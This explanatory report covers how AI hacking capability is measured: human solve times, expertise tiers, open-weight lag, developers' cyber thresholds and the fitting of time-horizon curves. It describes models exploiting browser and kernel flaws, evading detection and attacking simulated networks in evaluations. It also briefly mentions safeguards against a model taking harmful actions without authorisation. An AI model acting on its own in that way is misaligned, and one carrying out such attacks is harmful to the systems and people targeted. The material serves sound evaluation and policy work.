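
Four attempts per task is a small sample, and only the successful ones count. Suppose again that individual times follow a lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for the natural logarithm, and ignore failures. A single measured time then has a 95% chance of being within a factor of 7 of the typical time. With the same probability, the geometric mean of two times would be within a factor of 4, and that of four times within a factor of 2.7. Getting within a factor of 1.6 would take 16 successful attempts.

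Random errors of this kind partly cancel out over a suite of 200 tasks, but much less when a result depends on six long tasks with few timings each. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the fastest successful time for each task, and then only the slowest, and found their results largely robust.

Timing more contractors makes the average solve time more precise, but it doesn't correct for differences between the contractors and the people an evaluator wants to compare AI with. METR's contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which partly offsets their unfamiliarity with the code. Security experts who accept short contracts at $100 an hour may also differ from those who work full-time finding flaws in one kind of software.

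Readers can judge these problems only if evaluators publish enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. It also asks developers to describe what resources the participants could use and how the human test differed from the AI test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why, offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement, and say how they obtained it. These details would be just as useful for hacking tasks. Evaluators who time people should also publish how many failed and when each of them stopped, because others need those times to include the failures in their calculations.

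## What do labels such as apprentice, practitioner and expert mean?

Assigning a task an expertise tier takes much less work than measuring its solve time, because no one has to attempt the task. A specialist can read the task and its solution and judge what background a person would need. The label's accuracy depends on that judgement, which evaluators make in different ways.

### The schemes in use

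AISI and Irregular rate individual tasks. OpenAI has instead grouped CTF tasks by the kind of competition they belong to.

| Scheme | Label | Human level it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Technical non-expert | Some technical training but little or no security knowledge, such as a data analyst or engineer |
| AISI | Apprentice | 1 to 3 years of professional security experience; includes opportunistic criminals and less skilled hackers for hire |
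| AISI | Practitioner | 3 to 10 years, or a specialist in one domain, such as a ransomware developer |
| AISI | Expert | At least 10 years, with deep knowledge of several areas |
| OpenAI | High school | Contests for school students |
| OpenAI | University | Contests for university students |
| OpenAI | Professional | Contests for professionals |
| Irregular | Easy (score 0 to 3.9) | A newcomer to security research |
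| Irregular | Medium (4 to 6.9) | An experienced security researcher |
| Irregular | Hard (7 to 8.9) | An expert security researcher |
| Irregular | Expert (9 to 10) | Top security research skills |

The same label can refer to different skill levels. Irregular's "hard" tasks are those an expert researcher can solve, so AISI's "expert" tier is probably closer to them than to Irregular's "expert" tasks.

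AISI's definitions also vary a little. The summary of its Trends Report defines apprentice tasks as needing less than one year of experience, while the glossary gives one to three years. AISI used the one-to-three-year range again in July 2026. The practitioner tier covers people with very different jobs, including ransomware developers and analysts who monitor an organisation's network for attacks. Few people in either job could solve every practitioner task.

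AISI publishes results by tier but doesn't describe how it decides which tier a task belongs in. It has timed experts but reports no trial in which apprentices attempted the apprentice tasks, so outsiders can't check whether most people with one to three years of experience would solve them.

OpenAI's classes don't require anyone to judge individual tasks, but a single class can cover a very wide range of difficulty. Cybench's tasks, for example, all come from professional contests, yet the fastest teams solved some in minutes and needed more than a day for one. If the tasks come from real contests, people at the stated level have at least attempted them, but the class doesn't show how many succeeded.

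### How Irregular turns judgements into a score

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, designed SOLVE to make difficulty ratings comparable across competitions. Irregular wants to be able to report, for example, that an AI system consistently solves level 3 challenges, struggles at level 5 and can't solve level 7, without paying people to attempt every challenge.

A judge who knows the intended solution answers questions about four components:

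- how hard the code is to read and analyse
- how hard the flaw is to find
- how hard it is to write a working exploit for it
- how much specialised knowledge the challenge needs, for example in cryptography

Each of the four components gets a score from 0 to 10. A formula combines these into a total close to the highest score, because a challenge with short, readable code is still hard if the exploit is hard to write.

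SOLVE+, an extension for attacks with many steps, uses a formula of this kind. For *n* scores *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the combined score is:

ln(*e*^*c*₁ + … + *e*^*c*ₙ − (*n* − 1))

Because of the subtraction, components with a score of zero add nothing. A score of 3.0 combined with one of 1.9 gives 3.2, and two scores of 3.0 give 3.7. Three give about 4.1, which is enough to move from "easy" to "medium".

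Irregular applied SOLVE+ to a ten-step scenario that imitates APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Every step scored in the easy band, with the hardest at 3.4, but the whole scenario scored 5.4, which is medium. Planning and coordination contributed 0.84 points, and the rest came from combining the steps. Rating a long attack as harder than any of its steps makes sense, but how much harder depends on the formula. Irregular describes the weight it gives to planning as its current best estimate.

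Irregular tested the original SOLVE on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It compared the scores with three other measures using R², the share of the variation in one measure that can be explained by a straight-line relationship with another. R² was 0.83 for the number of teams that solved a challenge, 0.79 for the organisers' own difficulty labels and 0.72 for the first solve time, with team counts and solve times on logarithmic scales. R² between the number of solving teams and the first solve time was 0.88, so SOLVE did nearly as well as one could expect. But 16 challenges are a small sample, and a few had scores far from what the competition results suggested.

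The test supports SOLVE as a way to rank challenges, but it doesn't show that the bands match the people they describe. A competition record might show that 200 teams solved a challenge, but not whether any of their members were newcomers. Irregular itself considers it important to compare SOLVE scores with the performance of people at different levels of expertise.

Two judges may also give the same challenge different scores. To reduce this disagreement, SOLVE+ has a written description for each possible score on each of 21 sub-capabilities, and Irregular requires a colleague to review the scores before it uses a new scenario. Evaluators could measure the remaining disagreement by having two specialists rate the same tasks independently.

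### Results by tier

In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in AISI's tests. The rate was just over 10% in early 2024 and reached 50% in 2025. No model completed an expert task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

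The Decoder gives approximate results for Mythos Preview: 95% for technical non-experts, 85% for apprentices, 93% for practitioners and 73% for experts. The model seems to do better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks, but AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the two lower tiers and 50 million in the two higher ones. This makes differences between the lower and higher tiers hard to interpret, though readers can still compare models within a tier.

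The scaffold also affects performance. In an earlier experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

A later round of tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports expert-tier success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. These percentages are all consistent with five attempts at each of 21 tasks, or 105 attempts per model. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72.

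A difference of three attempts is too small to rank the two models. AISI calculates its margin of error from how much success rates vary between tasks. With 21 tasks and a success rate of about 70%, the standard error could be as high as 10 percentage points. The gap between Mythos Preview's two published scores, 73% and 68.6%, is larger than the gap between its score and GPT-5.5's in the later round. Both models have a larger lead over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

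Irregular found a similar jump on its own private tasks. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Each figure averages the results of the most capable models of the time, and scaffolds changed along with the models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Irregular helped to build AISI's advanced tasks, so the two organisations' results are also not fully independent.

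### How far open-weight models are behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. Defenders therefore want to know how soon such models will match the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, based partly on results at each skill tier.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks across the four tiers, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then looked for the closed model that performed most similarly and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of 4 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out 5 months earlier. Using the same method in 2025, AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

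This comparison is more convincing because GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 were comparable in all four tiers, not just on average. But the expert tier had only eight tasks, so each task counted for 12.5 percentage points. AISI also ran the full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt, and each open model still matched the same closed models.

The lag would be the same even if the tiers' human labels were wrong, because the comparison depends on the models taking the same test under similar conditions. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its setup for them.

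The upper end of the estimate comes from a cyber range rather than the tiers. On the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost 7 months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not among the leading models for hacking. An open model can therefore be closer to the frontier on self-contained tasks than on long attacks. However, AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

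The lag also describes only past progress. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will catch up with those two models within 7 months.

AISI planned to test another open-weight model, Kimi K3, on the same basis. It assessed the model with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 received only some of the tests because of how it was hosted, and the estimate of its overall capability relied on a single benchmark, ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. This suggests that Kimi K3 is better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, but a score on one benchmark can't replace the comparison across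 four tiers.

### A task's tier and a person's career

A task's tier describes what a person would need in order to solve that one task, so completing an expert-level task does not make a model an expert. Over ten years of experience, a human expert also learns to choose promising targets, notice when a plan is failing and judge which of many possible flaws is worth pursuing. A CTF task tests little of this, because its makers have already chosen the target and hidden a flaw in it.

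For people, success on one hard task is decent evidence of wider skill, because someone who can find a subtle memory error has usually learned many easier things first. It is weaker evidence for AI systems, which sometimes solve hard tasks but fail easier ones.

An earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert tasks but completed the 32-step network attack in only three of ten attempts, getting through 22 steps on average. It failed to complete a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI later reported that a newer version completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three. Neither range had active defenders, whom a real intruder may have to evade.

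Years of experience are also an imperfect measure of human skill. Schachner and Wachter (2026) note in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* that many Austrian CTF teams come from technical high schools. Strong players on these teams may solve tasks that AISI would rate as practitioner level without having worked in security, and someone with ten years in web security may fail an expert-level cryptography task. A score of 71% in the expert tier therefore doesn't mean that a model has 71% of an expert's ability, and human experts might not score 100%.

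Claims about the highest tier a model has reached need particular care because they can rest on a single success. AISI's 2025 milestone, for example, was the first model to complete any expert-level task. A 70% success rate requires a model to succeed on many different tasks.

### Does a tier predict how long a task takes?

If experts usually finish a task sooner than beginners, a person's level should help predict their solve time. Schachner and Wachter provide rare data on this from a survey of 29 people who had tried challenges from the Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. Respondents rated their own hacking skills and reported how long they had spent on each of five challenges. The table gives the mean times in hours, and a dash means there were no data.

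| Challenge | Difficulty label | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | Beginner | 3.0 | 1.69 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Cyber-Gateway | Easy | – | 0.95 | – | 0.1 |
| Nokia | Easy | 5.12 | 1.67 | – | 1.0 |
| KDF_Dream | Medium | – | 4.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | Hard | – | 7.67 | – | – |

Average times fall as skill rises on every challenge where the survey allows a comparison. On CorpoFeed, the only one with data for all four levels, beginners took about five times as long as experts. But several of these averages come from one to three people, and times vary widely within a level. One intermediate player reported spending 6 minutes on CorpoFeed and another 6 hours, so knowing that someone is "intermediate" would give only a very rough idea of how long they need.

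Some of the times come from failed attempts. Only one of the four people who tried KDF_Dream solved it, but the averages include all four times. The results table lists the only expert as having solved it, but the survey data record that person's one-hour attempt as unsuccessful. About seven in ten respondents had some experience using AI tools for hacking, so a few of the times may have been achieved with AI help.

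A challenge's difficulty label predicts time spent roughly as well as a player's level does. Intermediate players spent longer on the medium challenge than on the easy ones, and longest on the hard one. But the challenge labelled "beginner" took them slightly longer than either "easy" one.

Schachner, a computer science student with six years of experience operating IT systems but none in hacking, attempted the same five challenges with the help of the AI agent CAI. She would probably count as a technical non-expert under AISI's definitions. She solved the hard challenge in 4 hours, about half the intermediate players' average, but needed 7 hours for the beginner-level CorpoFeed, more than twice as long as beginners took. The agent couldn't use a debugging tool properly on CorpoFeed, so she had to do part of the work by hand. A task's difficulty for someone working with AI can depend on what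 the AI can do, and labels based on unaided people don't capture that. This was only one student, so it's unclear how common such cases are.

AISI's results also suggest that skill tiers and solve times measure different things. The narrow cyber suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt without that limit. Yet it failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-tier tasks. If both results come from the same set of tasks, most of those failures must have been on tasks that take an expert less than eight hours.

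## How do AI developers' safety frameworks use human skill levels?

AI developers also use test results to decide how to release a model. In a safety framework, a developer sets capability thresholds and commits to certain safeguards once a model reaches them. James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), counted twelve developers with such a framework in April 2026.

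Safety frameworks describe thresholds in words, while test results are numbers, so someone has to decide which scores count as reaching a threshold. Human skill levels could help with this decision. For example, if a threshold were "lets a beginner do a practitioner's work", evaluators could start from success rates at each skill level, but few developers describe cyber risk this way.

### The cyber thresholds

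OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. High models need safeguards against misuse before release, and Critical models need safeguards even during development.

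Neither definition specifies the user's skill level. High covers automating work that skilled people do now, and Critical covers an outcome that needs no person beyond whoever sets the goal. OpenAI uses skill levels elsewhere in the framework. Its High threshold for biology covers helping a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background to create known threats. For AI research, High means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

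OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it complies with new rules in California and the EU. The document builds on the Preparedness Framework and has nearly the same cyber definitions, but the tier that corresponds to High is about uplift to "small organizations". "Small" describes a group's size rather than its skill, so five amateurs and five former intelligence officers would both qualify.

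For the other developers, the table relies on James Zhang's collection of every phrase in their policies that describes a cyber attacker.

| Developer and policy | Description | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling operations | Skilled work that the model automates |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits or novel attacks without human help | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | "well-resourced state actors" | A very capable attacker |
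| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 (April 2026) | No attacker described | None |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2.0 (April 2026) | Finding what "would take human expert teams one month or more" | Expert work, measured in time |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (December 2025) | No attacker described | None |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking | A user with some training |
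| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | The ability of "low-skilled", "low-to-medium skilled" and expert actors | Users at several levels |

A policy may have a cyber threshold even if it doesn't describe an attacker. Anthropic does describe attackers for chemical and biological weapons, including people with undergraduate science degrees. The "state actors" in Google DeepMind's phrase may be people who could steal a model rather than its users, because the phrase appears on the same page as a discussion of who might steal one.

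Meta is the only developer in the table that uses human time. Its wording resembles a time horizon, but it counts a team's time rather than one person's. Evaluators would also struggle to test it with current tasks, because the longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours.

Magic, a smaller AI developer, describes the most specific attacker in the collection. Its 2024 policy imagines someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Magic considers a model dangerous if such a person, using the model, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. These conditions are specific enough that an evaluator could at least try to recreate them.

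### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, in February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sets out the reasoning. OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose one test for each skill:

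- **Professional CTFs** test whether a model can find and exploit flaws. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.
- **Cyber Range** tests whether a model can carry out a full operation in a simulated network.
- **CVE-Bench** tests consistency on real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges three times each and reported the average success rate.

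OpenAI set a "canary threshold" for each of the three tests. Missing one was a reason to conclude that a model wasn't High, but passing all three didn't prove that it was, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might have noticed the attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, although it left some range scenarios unsolved. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model was High, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

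OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, calling it OpenAI's first model that "hits" High.

Of the three tests, only the CTF test used human skill levels. An in-house expert judged whether each challenge required high school, college or professional skills, so the levels don't simply reflect the type of contest each challenge came from. OpenAI reported only the professional set. The descriptions of the three tests give no human solve times.

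A model can get a high pass@12 score on professional challenges without performing like a professional. If it solves a challenge in 10% of its attempts, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12. Pass@12 may still be a realistic measure of what an attacker can do with the model. AISI's long runs cost about $10 each, so 12 would cost about $120. But the attacker would need to be able to fail up to 11 times without being noticed.

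The human skill tier also doesn't explain why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but not its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models performed equally well on the professional CTFs, and OpenAI hadn't treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High because it wasn't consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102. If OpenAI judged consistency by this test alone, a very small improvement changed its decision. OpenAI's in-house experts considered the vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench relatively straightforward, so the higher score reflects solving fairly easy tasks more reliably rather than solving harder ones.

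### What Irregular found

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the same model's results in terms of human skill. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of short network security tasks, 72% of tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% of tasks on evading detection. It completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, even with up to 1,000 tool calls per run. It often found a plausible way in, then lost track of the plan or failed to adapt when an assumption proved wrong. Irregular judged it similar to GPT-5.2-Codex overall.

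Irregular concluded that the model offered a notable boost, "particularly for moderately skilled operators", and gave experts useful help on narrow subtasks. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's precaution, because a model can meet the definition of High either by automating whole operations or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The model failed every scenario, which is evidence that it can't automate whole operations, but its 72% score on exploitation tasks leaves open whether it can automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws.

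The claim about moderately skilled operators has weaker support. Irregular let the model work autonomously and reported no test in which people used it. Someone who can plan an attack but struggles to write exploits would plausibly benefit from a model with the opposite strengths. But Irregular doesn't define "moderately skilled", so its operator could be Amazon's undergraduate or someone with five years in the job, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

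### Why OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra Critical

The second decision came much closer to a positive finding. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its unreleased model, Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold.

OpenAI had by then retired both its CTF set and CVE-Bench because they were saturated, so the professional tier was no longer part of the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes harder tests built around real software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. OpenAI thought Astra's memory of flaws from training might have inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded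 with a different one it recalled. The company therefore built a new version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two zero-days it had discovered during the test.

In the lab tests closest to the threshold's wording, Astra attacked a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the released version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the released version. That took another 12 hours. Astra also built a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours.

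These are the hours the AI system worked, with up to 64 subagents running under the main agent. They don't indicate how long a person would need, and the card's account of these tests includes no human baseline.

Irregular's results for Astra include something like a skill label. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a set based on real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges labelled "Elite". Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although OpenAI's experts reported success against hardened software. Irregular and OpenAI may have used "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have given the model more time and computing power.

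The Critical threshold depends on that word. OpenAI's definition also requires exploits in "many" systems without saying how many. OpenAI made an overall judgement using strong evidence from two demanding targets, a set of benchmarks and outside tests, and no score based on human solve times or skill levels decided the outcome.

### The case for and against skill levels

Supporters of skill levels can point out that a model's danger depends on who would use it. Many more people have some technical training than can break into a hardened browser. A model that enables people with some training to do what experts can do could add many capable attackers, whereas a model that saves experts time lets existing attackers do more. A threshold that includes the user's skill separates these cases, and a policymaker can understand it without knowing what an exploit is.

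A description like Amazon's also gives evaluators something to test, because they could recruit undergraduates who have studied security and see what they achieve with the model. If the description were only "removes existing bottlenecks", they wouldn't know whom to recruit. James Zhang argues that two developers may appear to measure the same risk while imagining different attackers, so their results can't be compared.

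Critics can reply that the levels are too vague to base decisions on. Zhang's own survey supports this: many policies use terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without explaining them, and none of the descriptions in the survey shows how a task's tier corresponds to an attacker's skill. For example, a model might solve 90% of practitioner tasks when working alone. Whether this makes a "low-skilled actor" as dangerous as a practitioner depends on that person's ability to do what the tasks leave out, such as choosing a target.

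A single skill level also describes AI systems poorly. Astra's average success rate in one of Irregular's suites was 100% for finding and exploiting flaws but 52% for evading detection. Rating Astra "expert" or "intermediate" overall would misstate one of these abilities.

As models become more autonomous, the user's skill matters less. If a model needs only a goal, a beginner can supply it almost as well as an expert. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra also cover harmful actions that the model takes without anyone's authorisation. A threshold based on the user's skill would not cover this case, because there is no attacker.

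OpenAI made both of its 2026 decisions using a threshold that doesn't refer to a human skill level, which supports the critics on one point. But the threshold is still imprecise, because "many" and "hardened" leave about as much room for judgement as "moderately skilled" does.

### An attempt to define attackers

James Zhang proposes replacing labels such as "moderately skilled" with a profile of six attributes:

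| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI models | Prompts them through existing interfaces | Develops new capabilities |
| Knowledge of the field, such as hacking | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution with at least 100 members |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities |
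| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time spent on the objective | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

The last attribute, which Zhang calls "time horizon", is the attacker's patience and is unrelated to an AI system's time horizon. Infrastructure has four tiers and each of the other attributes has five, so there are 12,500 possible profiles. Developers would have to choose a few that worry them and design tests for those.

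The profiles can change how an evaluator runs a test. If the attacker already knows how to do part of a task, the evaluator can give the model that part as a hint, so that it doesn't fail at a step where the attacker wouldn't need help. If the attacker can retrain a model, the evaluator should test retrained versions. The evaluator could also base the token budget and the number of attempts on the attacker's money tier. At $10 per run, even someone in the lowest tier could afford almost 100 attempts.

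Assigning the tiers still takes judgement. In one of Zhang's own examples, a criminal group of five has "intermediate" AI skills and rented infrastructure. Yet Zhang rates the group's AI skills as "advanced", one tier higher, and places its infrastructure in the tier for attackers who own and control their equipment. Two of the six ratings therefore don't seem to match the description. If the taxonomy's creator can be off by a tier, separate developers would probably disagree at least as often.

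The taxonomy also doesn't connect its descriptions of people to tasks. Its middle tier for knowledge of the field covers someone with some specific expertise who can plan an approach. That person might be an apprentice or a practitioner on AISI's scale, and Zhang gives no solve times or success rates that would help decide which. To connect the two, evaluators would need to recruit people who fit a profile and have them attempt tasks from each tier, with and without the model.

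## How is a cyber time horizon calculated?

A time horizon takes more calculation than a first solve time or an expertise tier. Evaluators start with a long list of successes and failures and end with a single length of time. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method for software tasks in 2025, and Peters, AISI and Lyptus Research have since applied it to hacking. It has four steps:

1. Give every task a human time, either measured or estimated.
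2. Run the AI agent on every task, preferably several times, and record each run as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. Find the human time at which the curve passes through 50% or 80%.

To measure progress, evaluators repeat this for models released at different times and fit a trend to the results.

### Fitting the curve

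Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. With task length on a scale of doublings, its formula is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)))

- P(success) is the agent's chance of completing a task, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*.
- *t* is the task's human time in minutes.
- log₂ *t* is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 minute to *t*. It is 3 for an 8-minute task and 6 for a 64-minute task.
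- *a* reflects the agent's overall ability. A higher *a* raises the chance of success on every task.
- *b* is the slope. The larger it is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent attempts seven tasks ten times each. The results below are invented.

| Human time | log₂ *t* | Successes in 10 runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 3 | 10 | 89% |
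| 16 minutes | 4 | 6 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 8 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 4 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | 3 | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | 4 | 20% |
| 512 minutes | 9 | 0 | 11% |

To fit the curve, the evaluator finds the values of *a* and *b* that make these results most probable. The probability of the results is the product of 70 terms, P for each success and 1 − P for each failure. This product is largest when *a* is about 4.2 and *b* is about 0.7.

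In the fitted curve, each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by *e*^(−*b*), which is almost exactly one half when *b* is 0.7. The fitted odds are therefore 1 to 1 at 64 minutes, 1 to 2 at 128 minutes and 1 to 4 at 256 minutes. The agent did better than expected on the 256-minute task and worse than expected on the 16-minute one. Such differences are normal, because human time is only one of the things that make a task hard for AI.

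### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

The chance of success is 50% when *a* − *b* log₂ *t* equals zero. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(*a*/*b*), which is 2⁶ = 64 minutes in the example.

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the same expression has to equal ln 4, or about 1.39. This gives:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−ln 4 / *b*)

With a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and *b* = 0.7, the 80% horizon is 64 × 2^(−1.98), or about 16 minutes. Halving the task length roughly doubles the odds of success, so two halvings raise the odds from 1:1 (50%) to 4:1 (80%).

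A steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together. With a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, the 80% horizon would be about 32 minutes if *b* were 1.4, but only about 4 minutes if *b* were 0.35. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *b* between about 0.5 and 0.7.

METR's formula uses natural logarithms instead of doublings, so its slope is *b* divided by ln 2. For example, a *b* of 0.7 becomes a slope of about 1.0. Both formulas give the same horizons.

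Both horizons depend on the same *a* and *b*, so they are not independent measurements. Suppose the agent in the table improves and now solves the 512-minute task in five runs out of ten, with no other change. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter. The 50% horizon rises from 64 to about 117 minutes, but the 80% horizon falls from 16 to about 9 minutes, even though the agent did no worse on any task. METR (2026) acknowledges this problem and would prefer a more flexible curve, but has too few tasks to fit one with many more parameters.

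### The parent idea: item response theory

The method is adapted from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from who answered what correctly. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*θ* − *d*)))

Here *θ* is the person's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. *s* measures how sharply the question separates people whose ability is just above *d* from people whose ability is just below it.

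An exam designer has to estimate ability (*θ*), difficulty (*d*) and slope (*s*) together from the answers. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty to the logarithm of its human time. The agent's ability is then the logarithm of its 50% horizon, so the result can be expressed in minutes instead of as an abstract score. They also give each agent, rather than each task, its own slope. This lets them fit each agent separately, whereas in ordinary item response theory one test-taker's score can change when others join the test.

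This method assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be only roughly true of METR's tasks. *BRIDGE* instead first estimates task difficulty from the results of many AI models, then looks for a relationship with human time.

### Choices that change the answer

**Weighting related tasks.** A suite may contain several versions of one puzzle, and an agent that can solve one can probably solve the others. Kwa and colleagues therefore give each task in a family of *n* similar tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. In a later note on modelling choices, METR (2026) found that dropping these weights changes its horizons by less than 10%.

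Evaluators can estimate a separate slope, *b*, for each model or one slope shared by all of them. METR's published horizons use separate slopes. The note on modelling choices tested both versions by predicting results on task families left out of the fit, and a shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. It would prevent the odd result above, where an agent improved but its 80% horizon fell. But it makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so a trend in 80% horizons could no longer show whether newer models had become more consistent.

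A logistic curve comes very close to 100% on short tasks, so a few careless failures there have a large effect on the fit. They flatten the whole curve, which raises the success rate it predicts on the longest tasks. When METR tried replacing Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon on software tasks fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation also made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

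**The shape of the curve.** Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, according to the same note. One alternative, the half-life model, assumes that an agent's risk of failure is the same for every minute a task takes a human, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes instead of 16. The researcher Toby Ord found that this model explained METR's original data well, but later concluded that the risk seems to decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a curve fitted across different tasks can't show how risk changes within one task. If some tasks are nearly hopeless for an agent and others are easy, the curve can look as if risk declines even when the risk within each task is constant.

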